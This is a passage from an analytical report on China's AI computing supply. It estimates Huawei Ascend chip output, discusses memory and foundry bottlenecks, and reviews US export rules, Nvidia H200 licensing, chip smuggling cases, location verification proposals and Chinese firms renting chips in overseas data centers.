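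Huawei also promised to publish most of CANN's code by the end of 2025, so that customers could find and fix problems themselves. Developers can also write kernels in a language that works on several brands of chip. DeepSeek did this in September 2025, when it released a model with kernels in both CUDA and TileLang, a language created by Chinese researchers.

Software is less of a barrier for inference than for training, because a finished model repeats the same operations and engineers can optimize them once for millions of users. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports Xu's claim that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, though Huawei acknowledges that Nvidia's share is hard to measure. Customers may have switched mainly because they couldn't get Nvidia's chips.

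### Training models on Chinese chips

Companies have trained large models on Chinese chips, and the developers of the best-documented ones also make the chips:

| Model | Developer | Weights | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra (2025) | Huawei | 135 billion | 8,192 Ascends |
| Pangu Ultra MoE (2025) | Huawei | 718 billion, of which 39 billion are active | About 6,000 Ascends |
| Qianfan-VL (2025) | Baidu | Up to 70 billion | More than 5,000 Kunlun P800s |
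| GLM-Image (2026) | Zhipu | 16 billion | Ascends, number not disclosed |

Huawei trained Pangu Ultra, which has 135 billion weights, on 13.2 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the run took about 10²⁵ operations (6 × 135 billion × 13.2 trillion). Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, also from 2025, took about 50 times as many. Pangu Ultra shows that thousands of Ascend chips can complete a large training run, but not that they can train a frontier model.

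Huawei reported that the chips achieved over 50% of their theoretical speed with Pangu Ultra, but only 30% with Pangu Ultra MoE. The second model sends each token to different groups of weights spread across many chips, so the chips have to communicate more. Most leading Chinese models now have this design.

In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent a team of engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a successful training run. People familiar with the work blamed unstable chips, slow connections between them and poor software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference.

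The division hasn't changed much since then. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still rely largely on Nvidia for training. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data center in Inner Mongolia to run its models rather than train them.

Huawei may have succeeded where DeepSeek failed because its engineers know the chips, can change the software, and can design a model to suit both. An independent developer usually has a model in mind already and wants to release it before competitors release theirs, so a few months of debugging could cost it more than the chips.

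### Other Chinese designers

Cambricon, which grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is one of Huawei's main rivals. According to McGuire, Cambricon's Siyuan 590 has 80% of the performance of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020.

Alibaba and Baidu design chips partly for their own data centers. According to specifications shown on Chinese state television in September 2025, a chip from Alibaba's T-Head unit has 96 GB of memory, the same as Nvidia's H20. Baidu's Kunlunxin unit has built a cluster of 30,000 P800 chips. It has announced an inference chip, the M100, for 2026 and the M300, which can also train models, for 2027. These units have an advantage over smaller designers because their parent companies can adapt AI models to the chips and guarantee orders.

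A former head of Nvidia's China business founded Moore Threads, whose software helps customers convert CUDA programs to run on its GPUs. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that Moore Threads has adapted its platform to models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. MetaX, another GPU designer, says it began mass production of its C600 in May 2026 using an entirely domestic manufacturing process.

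A good chip design is of little use without a foundry to make it, as Biren found. In 2022 it presented the BR100, a 7 nm chip with 77 billion transistors, which it said could outperform the A100. TSMC suspended production that October because of the new US rules. A year later, BIS put Biren and Moore Threads on the Entity List.

The number of designers also makes the software problem worse. The House Select Committee counts about a dozen Chinese chipmakers with incompatible software, so a developer who has adapted a model to one company's chips must redo much of the work for another's. In China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026), Gao Linli, a senior vice-president at Moore Threads, calls the cost "too high" and argues that the same code should run on all Chinese chips. Huawei could offer CANN as the common standard, but its competitors would then depend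 on software that Huawei designs for its own hardware.

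## How much AI computing power China can make for itself

Huawei makes most of China's AI chips and will probably produce between 1.25 million and 1.5 million of them in 2026. Those chips will have about as much computing power as 200,000 to 230,000 of Nvidia's B300s, or roughly 3% of the computing power of American-designed chips in one forecast. Many of Huawei's chips contain foreign memory, so China could make far fewer on its own.

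### Estimating production step by step

Chinese companies don't publish their AI chip output, so analysts have to estimate it. For the Ascend 910C, the calculation goes like this:

1. Multiply the number of wafers SMIC uses for Ascends by the number of dies on each. A 300 mm wafer holds about 80 dies of 665 square millimeters, not counting incomplete ones at the edge.
2. Multiply by the yield to get the number of working dies.
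3. Divide by two, because each 910C has two dies.
4. Separately, divide the supply of HBM stacks by eight, the number in each 910C.
5. Take the smaller of the two results and subtract the packages that fail during assembly.

Here is the calculation for 2026, using only Chinese dies and Chinese HBM:

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers per month for Ascends | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Yield | 20% | 50% |
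| HBM stacks per year | 2 million | 7 million |
| Packages that work | 70% | 80% |
| Chips, if only dies were limited | 340,000 | 3.8 million |
| Chips, if only memory were limited | 175,000 | 700,000 |
| **Actual output** | **175,000** | **700,000** |
| Output in B300-equivalents | 35,000 | 140,000 |

The high wafer figure comes from SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), which estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and that Ascend chips would need at most 20,000. The low memory figure is also theirs, and the high memory figure is Grunewald and Akula's optimistic guess from February. The last row uses TPP, and a 910C has a fifth of the TPP of a B300.

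Memory supply affects the result most. In the low case, using more wafers or raising the yield to 50% would add nothing, because there would be no memory for the extra dies. Raising the HBM supply to 7 million stacks would nearly double output to 340,000 chips, at which point dies would run short. In the high case, cutting the HBM supply to 2 million stacks would reduce output from 700,000 chips to 200,000, while cutting only the wafers or only the yield to its low value would not change output.

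The supply of dies could become the limit on chip production if yields are very poor. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cites yield estimates as low as 5%. At that yield, 5,000 wafers a month would provide enough dies for only 84,000 chips.

### How foreign parts inflated earlier output

Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. The 2025 chips would have needed nearly 6 million HBM stacks. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) cites a projection that CXMT would make only 40,000 stacks that year, enough for 5,000 910Cs. Almost all the memory therefore came from Huawei's stockpile or from smuggling.

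The dies could have been foreign too. Huawei's shipments in 2024 and 2025 required a little over 2 million dies, not counting packaging losses. If TSMC made 2.9 million dies for Huawei through Sophgo, as Patel and colleagues estimate, nearly every Ascend sold in those two years could have used them. SMIC also made some dies, but IFP noted in October 2025 that every publicly known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found TSMC dies and Korean memory. Huawei's output in 2025 is therefore poor evidence of what Chinese factories could produce.

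Foreign memory still matters in 2026. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's production this year from the memory available for each type of chip:

| Chip | Source of memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Samsung stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

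The total is 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. A third of them use foreign memory, and these chips provide over 40% of the computing power. Epoch AI inferred the amount of smuggling partly from unusual jumps in two Samsung distributors' revenue and calls that part of its estimate highly speculative.

Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as a type of HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory found in phones, because its bandwidth is low and a purported photograph shows it sitting too far from the processor to be HBM.

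The figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high. In late October, CXMT was still preparing for limited production of HBM3E. A month later, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet. If none of those chips were finished this year, Huawei's total would fall to about 1.26 million chips, or 760,000 H100-equivalents.

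### Comparing the published estimates

| Estimate | Huawei in 2025 | Huawei in 2026 | 2026 in B300-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 (all of China) | None | None | Official statement |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 | 62,000 | Factory capacity and Chinese HBM |
| Huawei's reported plan, September 2025 | None | 600,000 910Cs; up to 1.6 million dies for all models | 160,000 | Unnamed sources |
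| McGuire, December 2025 | 400,000 or 800,000 | 1 million or 2 million | 167,000 or 333,000 | Assumed growth from earlier estimates |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | 232,000 | Supply of each type of memory |

IFP converted the second and third estimates into B300-equivalents, and the others are calculated from the chips' TPP. IFP's conversions produced its widely quoted figure of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents for Huawei's 2026 output, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. The US figure covers all chips designed by US companies, wherever they are made.

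The two ends of IFP's range measure different things, so the range isn't a margin of error. The low end is a forecast of what Huawei could make with only Chinese HBM. The high end is based on Huawei's plan, which KrASIA's *Huawei plans to double chip output in 2026* reported, citing people familiar with the matter. That plan included dies Huawei already had in storage, according to the Bloomberg report reproduced by IEEE ComSoc.

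Epoch AI's estimate is above the top of that range. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI thinks Huawei had enough left for another 280,000 910Cs. Patel and colleagues also considered slower memory unsuitable for leading language models, but Huawei used it in a chip designed for processing users' prompts, which requires less bandwidth than generating answers.

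McGuire described 800,000 chips in 2025 as double the highest public estimate, but SemiAnalysis had published almost exactly that number three months earlier. McGuire credited SemiAnalysis with an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 for 2025, which appears to be SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026.

IFP, citing the investment bank Bernstein, assumes that other Chinese designers together produce half as much computing power as Huawei, while Epoch AI's assumptions imply about a quarter. If Epoch AI is right about Huawei, China as a whole will make roughly 290,000 to 350,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, or 4% to 5% of IFP's American figure.

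The comparison also depends on the number format used to measure chip speed. A later IFP analysis gives the United States a 21-fold advantage in chips produced in 2026 if Nvidia's Blackwell chips are rated by their 8-bit speed, and a 49-fold advantage if they are rated by their 4-bit speed.

### Who benefits from a high or low estimate

IFP and McGuire both oppose selling China better American chips, and low estimates of Huawei's output help their case. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, June 2026) cited IFP's range to a US Senate committee while arguing for tighter controls. Low estimates also suggest that the Commerce Department's controls are working.

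Nvidia benefits from high estimates because it can argue that export controls are giving the Chinese market to a serious rival. High estimates also benefit Chinese chipmakers. SMIC's and Hua Hong's shares rose more than 4% after the report of Huawei's plan to increase output. SemiAnalysis has a mixed position. It argued that SMIC could make millions of Ascend dies but that memory would limit Huawei, and it called for stricter controls on memory.

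These interests are a reason to check the assumptions, but they don't explain the whole gap. McGuire included a case with twice as many Huawei chips and still found that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI, using a different method, puts the share at just under 4%, and at 6% even at the extremes of its uncertainty ranges.

### Is memory or SMIC the bottleneck?

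In September 2025, Patel and colleagues identified high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the bottleneck in Chinese AI chip production, but in July 2026, Liang and Li identified SMIC's 7 nm-class capacity instead. Calculating how many wafers Huawei would need for Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips would help test these claims.

Each Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimeters each, and a wafer holds around 143 such dies. If 20% to 50% of dies and 80% of packages work, Huawei needs about 5,000 to 13,000 wafers a month for all its Ascends, even if it has no TSMC-made dies left. Its phones need up to 12,000 more. If SMIC can process 50,000 advanced wafers a month, at least half are left for other customers. But if SMIC's real capacity is only 25,000, Huawei could use all of it when yields are poor.

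Huawei's design of the 950PR also suggests that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a bottleneck. The chip has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, a sacrifice that makes sense if Huawei couldn't get enough HBM. Patel and colleagues note that during trade talks, China asked the United States to relax its HBM controls but didn't ask for more access to TSMC or lithography machines.

Some evidence suggests that factors other than the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) may limit Huawei's chip production. Huawei reduced the size of its dies from 665 to 400 square millimeters, probably to improve yields at SMIC. Tom's Hardware reported that the 750,000 950PR chips Huawei planned to make would fall short of demand. If Epoch AI is right that this chip doesn't use HBM, an HBM shortage can't be the direct cause, but a shortage of packaging or other memory could be.

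A Maybank analyst quoted in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Tian and Ng, 2026) said that SMIC was running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of over a year for the latest chips. But the 98% figure appears to include SMIC's older technology, and a shortage of either dies or memory could cause the delays.

HBM supply most likely limits production of the 910C and 950DT, Huawei's best chips for training models and generating answers. SMIC's capacity probably matters more for the 950PR and for smaller designers, which have to compete with Huawei for wafers. Liang and Li covered 15 chipmakers, while Patel and colleagues focused on Huawei, so both could be right.

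### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

| Forecast | Huawei's output in H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, 2027, median | About 1 million | 1% | 2 million Ascend 950s |
| McGuire, 2027, high | About 2 million | 2% | 4 million Ascend 950s |
| Epoch AI, 2028, Chinese HBM only | Just under 1 million | About 1% | CXMT expands HBM production rapidly |
| Epoch AI, 2028, heavy smuggling | About 11 million | 11% | Smugglers bring in ten times Huawei's Chinese supply of HBM |

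McGuire's forecasts assume that Huawei will still be making only Ascend 950s in 2027. The faster 960DT is now due early that year, but it needs 288 GB of HBM, three times as much as the smaller version of the 950DT, and is only twice as fast. If HBM remains the bottleneck, switching from that version to the 960DT would reduce the total computing power Huawei can produce by a third.

Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 uses SemiAnalysis's projection that CXMT will process 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. It assumes that Huawei's share of this memory will fall from 75% to 65% as other chip designers grow. CXMT's slow start makes the 2026 target doubtful. But Huawei's real output could be higher than forecast, because the forecast leaves out smuggled HBM and chips that use other memory, such as the 950PR.

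Huawei's output could fall in 2027 before it rises again. The 430,000 910Cs that Epoch AI estimates for 2026 depend on a stockpile of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei can't easily replace, and Epoch AI expects it to run out this year. Huawei would then need much more HBM from CXMT or smugglers, or would have to make more chips that don't use it.

Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2028. It estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei in 2026, but will have only 11 times as much in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7-fold to 9-fold. Huawei could narrow that gap by putting more processing power in each chip, though it would need more wafers from SMIC to do so.

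The outlook is somewhat better for inference, where memory bandwidth matters more. The total bandwidth of the chips Huawei makes with Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's total in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

Huawei would remain well behind Nvidia even if China made far more high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that China processes 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

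## Nvidia chips in China: licensed sales and smuggling

Nvidia is still a major supplier of AI chips in China. It had 55% of the market in 2025, according to Sigrid Wang of the advisory firm Hutong Research, whom Kok and colleagues quote. Some of its chips there are weaker models it designed to comply with the US rules, and smugglers brought in others. In 2026 the US government also licensed sales of the H200, a full-strength chip from 2024, but Beijing let few in.

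### The chips Nvidia made to fit the rules

| Chip | What Nvidia changed | When the US stopped sales |
|---|---|---|
| A800 (2022) | Slowed the A100's connections to other chips from 600 to 400 GB per second | October 2023 |
| H800 (2023) | Slowed the H100's connections from 900 to 400 GB per second | October 2023 |
| H20 (2024) | Cut the H100's calculating speed by 85%, but kept its connections and gave it faster memory | April 2025; licenses available again from August |

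The H800 was good enough to train a leading model. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them in about two months. To cope with the slow connections, its engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication.

The H20 was much worse for training, which depends mainly on computing speed. If it had worked as efficiently as the H800, the same training run on 2,048 H20s would have taken more than a year.

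For inference, the H20's faster memory can make it faster than the H100, but this advantage disappears when many users share the chip. Each user adds two operations per weight. In the time it takes to read a one-byte weight, the H20 can perform about 74 operations at 8-bit precision, so calculation becomes the bottleneck at about 37 users, compared with about 295 for the H100. The H20 is also slow at processing long prompts, because a chip handles many of a prompt's tokens at once, which again makes calculation the bottleneck.

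In July 2024 the Financial Times, citing SemiAnalysis, reported that Nvidia was on course to deliver more than a million H20 chips to China that year, worth about $12 billion. When the US government began requiring a license to export the H20 to China in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock it could no longer sell.

That August, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China in return for licenses. Critics pointed out that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. By then, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had "backdoors", which Nvidia denied, and Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

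### The January 2026 rule

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. BIS issued a rule implementing the policy the following month. An application qualifies for case-by-case review if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 TB per second. The H200 reaches about three quarters of each limit. AMD's MI325X also qualifies, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips are much too fast to qualify.

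The bandwidth limit accounts for fast memory, which TPP doesn't measure. The rule also covers only chips already on sale in the United States in January 2026, so Nvidia can't design a new chip for China that just fits the limits.

The exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

- the sale won't delay American orders or take foundry capacity away from American customers;
- its total exports of the chip to China and Macau won't exceed half of what it has shipped to users in the United States since the chip's launch;
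- no military user or company on the Entity List will get the chips or remote access to them;
- a cloud company that buys the chips won't transfer models trained on them to users it hasn't disclosed to BIS.

The volume limit is generous for a chip on sale since 2024. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US licensed up to 100,000 H200s for each buyer. If all ten approved companies bought that many, Nvidia would need to have shipped 2 million H200s to American users to stay within the limit.

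The rule applies only to exports from the United States. BIS still presumes it will refuse a license to ship an H200 directly from Taiwan to China. On the day of the rule, Trump also imposed a 25% tariff on such chips when they pass through the United States on their way to foreign customers. The law firm Baker McKenzie concludes that the easier licensing policy appears to be tied to this tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States, pay the tariff and have a laboratory test samples before sending them to China. The arrangement probably has a firmer legal basis than the 15% deal for the H20 because the government collects the tariff on imports.

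### Why few H200s arrived

In July 2026, six months after the rule, the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by August.

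The main obstacle was Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters article, reports that officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training. The total might be under 200,000 chips. Officials wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference, where Chinese chips are more competitive.

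The Reuters report also cites two unnamed people who said that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Measured by how fast they calculate, those chips have as much computing power as about 158,000 of Nvidia's B300s, or 70% to 80% of the computing power that Huawei will probably produce in 2026.

Hong Kong may have been a compromise between US and Chinese rules. US export law treats it as part of China, so the January policy covers shipments there. James reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. But Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* says Hong Kong can't power most of the chips. With cooling and networking, 600,000 H200s would use about 765 megawatts, or roughly 8% of the city's peak electricity demand.

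The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters report, says Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. At $25,000 each, that would be about 96,000 chips. Nvidia may not have counted most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales yet, or there may be far fewer than the sources said.

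On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no plans to resume. She didn't give a reason. The US had announced its new restrictions on overseas data centers the day before, and Nvidia was under pressure over smuggling. Beijing's import limits also made further shipments less useful.

Chinese companies have also turned to weaker Nvidia products they can buy without a US license. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. Many of these cards may never arrive. In September 2025, Chinese regulators told companies to stop buying a similar card, the RTX Pro 6000D.

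### Prosecutions

Criminal cases are the strongest evidence of smuggling, but they cover only schemes that investigators found. The largest involves servers from a US manufacturer widely believed to be Super Micro Computer. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) reports that in March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the company with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI technology to China, starting around October 2023.

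One of the three, contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October. Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). If an eight-chip server costs $400,000, then $2.5 billion would buy about 50,000 chips.

Other cases are smaller. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers worth about $390 million.

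### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, was one of Nvidia's largest customers. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) reports that US officials have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed helped Chinese customers obtain restricted chips, and that the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

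On November 23, 2026, BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, the first additions since October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips. BIS did not say that any diversion had occurred.

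Until November 2026, Chinese companies could often legally rent chips in Southeast Asian data centers, so proving that Megaspeed had Chinese customers would not prove smuggling. Investigators would have to show that restricted chips went to China or that Megaspeed broke the rules in some other way.

### Testing the 1.5-gigawatt estimate

The SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If that figure includes cooling and networking, it would be enough to power about 1.2 million H200s or 750,000 B300s. Even the H200s would have more computing power than all the AI chips Huawei will probably make in 2026.

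Part of the evidence comes from customs data, in which the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. This is partly because when a Taiwanese server passes through Malaysia, for example, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, while China records an import of Taiwanese origin. An unrestricted server would create the same mismatch, so the gap shows that many servers take an indirect route, but not how many contain restricted chips.

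Prices provide better evidence. Nanos and colleagues use trade data for Indonesia and Malaysia to calculate an average server price of $350,000 to $450,000, after a sharp rise in 2026. An ordinary server might cost $15,000. A server with eight RTX Pro 5500s, which are legal to sell to China, would probably cost a little over $100,000. An average of around $400,000 is therefore hard to explain unless some of the servers contain restricted chips.

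The average doesn't determine how many AI servers there were. If AI servers cost $500,000 each and the rest cost $15,000 each, about 79% of the shipments would be AI servers. If the AI systems were large racks worth $3.5 million each, they would be only 11% of shipments. In both cases, AI systems would account for more than 95% of the money.

This argument works only for servers that went on to China. Data centers in Malaysia also buy expensive AI servers, so a high average price for deliveries there would not be evidence of smuggling. Nanos and colleagues say that many of the servers in their data were direct imports into China, but they don't publish enough detail to separate the two groups completely.

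They put the value of the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that would buy about 220,000 chips. These would use 280 megawatts if they were H200s and 440 if they were B300s, so the public trade data support only about 20% to 30% of the 1.5 gigawatts. Evidence for the rest would have to come from earlier years, routes missing from these figures, or SemiAnalysis's private data. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source is re-exports from the United States. SemiAnalysis sells the full data to subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check the total.

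An earlier estimate was much lower. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Smuggling could have grown a lot since then, especially as demand rose.

Prices in China suggest that smugglers can't meet that demand. In the Reuters report on Hong Kong, a source said that by the end of October sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $890,000) for an eight-chip H200 server, three times as much as a year earlier. The asking price for servers with newer Blackwell chips was over 20 million yuan. Some buyers paid less. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) found a university purchase that month at 437,350 yuan per H200, or about 3.5 million yuan for eight, not counting the rest of the server.

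Large-scale smuggling is therefore very likely, probably involving hundreds of thousands of chips. The 1.5-gigawatt figure is possible, but the public evidence doesn't establish it.

### Nvidia's position and the December hearings

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. Huang resigned in November 2026 after admitting to an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. The board reinstated him on November 23, after President Trump urged it to.

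Members of two House committees questioned Huang for 12 hours on December 1. According to *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026), a senior House Republican said Huang had "recanted" his position that there was little or no smuggling to China. In a prepared statement, Huang maintained that, "to the best of my knowledge", Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. He also said that Nvidia had, to his knowledge, followed the law, and that it had not sold restricted chips to customers it believed were sending them to China.

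The committees complained that Huang had avoided their questions. They counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", according to PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). These answers strengthened the argument that the government shouldn't rely on Nvidia to police its customers, though they don't settle whether the company knew about any smuggling.

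Two days later, senators from both parties criticized Nvidia at a public hearing. In Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, says that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, accuses Huang of lying to justify sales to China and blames the Trump administration for allowing them.

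Huang still argues that American companies should be able to compete in China within limits set for national security. Otherwise, in his view, Huawei will gain customers and scale, and Chinese technology will spread to other countries. Nvidia profits from this policy, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. Beijing's restrictions do weaken the argument, because Huawei will gain many of those customers anyway if Chinese officials refuse to let in licensed Nvidia chips.

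The White House has become more cautious too. Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said in late November that the US would tighten its controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, and that sales of the next generation would face stricter procedures (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).

### Verifying where a chip is

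The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced AI chips to include a way to verify their location. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. The defense bill that the House released on December 8, 2026 includes a measure with the same name.

One proposed method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, so the answer sets a limit:

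maximum distance in km = round-trip time in milliseconds × 200 ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore checks the location of a chip that should be in Malaysia. If the response arrives 5 milliseconds after the request, the chip is at most 500 km away. It can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, because a response from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer.

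The method doesn't need GPS, which works poorly inside a data center, and BIS could use the results to decide where to send its few inspectors. But the secret key has to be secure, and the measurement is too coarse to distinguish nearby places on opposite sides of a border, such as Hong Kong and Shenzhen. A chip that is offline can't respond, though the missing response would be a reason to investigate.

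Nvidia opposes any requirement to build backdoors or remote "kill switches" into its chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them. It has developed optional software for customers to check their chips' locations. Checking a chip's location doesn't require the power to shut it down, but Beijing distrusts location checks too. When Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about the H20 in 2025, they cited American calls for location tracking. A US tracking requirement could therefore give Beijing another reason to keep licensed chips out.

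Location checks also can't show who is using a chip. A chip in Malaysia would pass the check even if a company in Shanghai were using it over the internet.

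## Renting American chips in data centers abroad

Until November 2026, companies in China could legally use Nvidia's best chips over the internet, as long as someone else owned the chips and kept them outside China. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, quoted by Kok and colleagues, estimates that overseas data centers supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. A US rule that took effect on November 19 requires a license for most large rentals of this kind.

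### Why renting was legal

The export rules controlled where chips were sent, but a chip rented remotely stays in the data center. The customer in China sends it data and instructions and gets results back. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and it reaffirmed that view in 2014. BIS took a similar position on software that foreigners could use on an American server but couldn't download.

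The need for an export license depended on who owned the chips. Since 2023, suppliers have needed a license to sell advanced AI chips to a Chinese company's own data center in Malaysia. But a Malaysian company could buy the same chips without a license and rent them all to a Chinese customer.

The customer could also take the finished model home. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule's limits on exporting weights.

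### How Chinese companies used overseas data centers

TechSpot reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in data centers abroad that typically used chips from the H100 and A100 families. A data center executive in Singapore called this "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the best hardware without breaking the rules. Megaspeed, which is under investigation over possible smuggling, rented out chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia.

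The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought 32 racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 2,300 in all, for use by INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai.

American cloud companies have also rented chips to Chinese companies. ByteDance is Oracle's largest customer, according to SemiAnalysis. The two companies' biggest shared cluster, in Southeast Asia, was expected to reach about 250,000 B300-equivalents in the summer of 2026. That would exceed the combined computing power of all the AI chips Huawei will probably make this year.

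*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a US agency was mapping these rentals by August 2026. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had drawn attention to them. *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (International Business Times, 2026) described companies hurrying to reserve capacity in early November, days before the new rule.

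### How much computing power China rents

Cloud companies rarely disclose their customers, so the estimates are rough. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies could be renting anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The high figure is the most that could be left for them after American AI developers have rented their share. According to the post, a number around 670,000 is more likely if press reports of individual deals are accurate.

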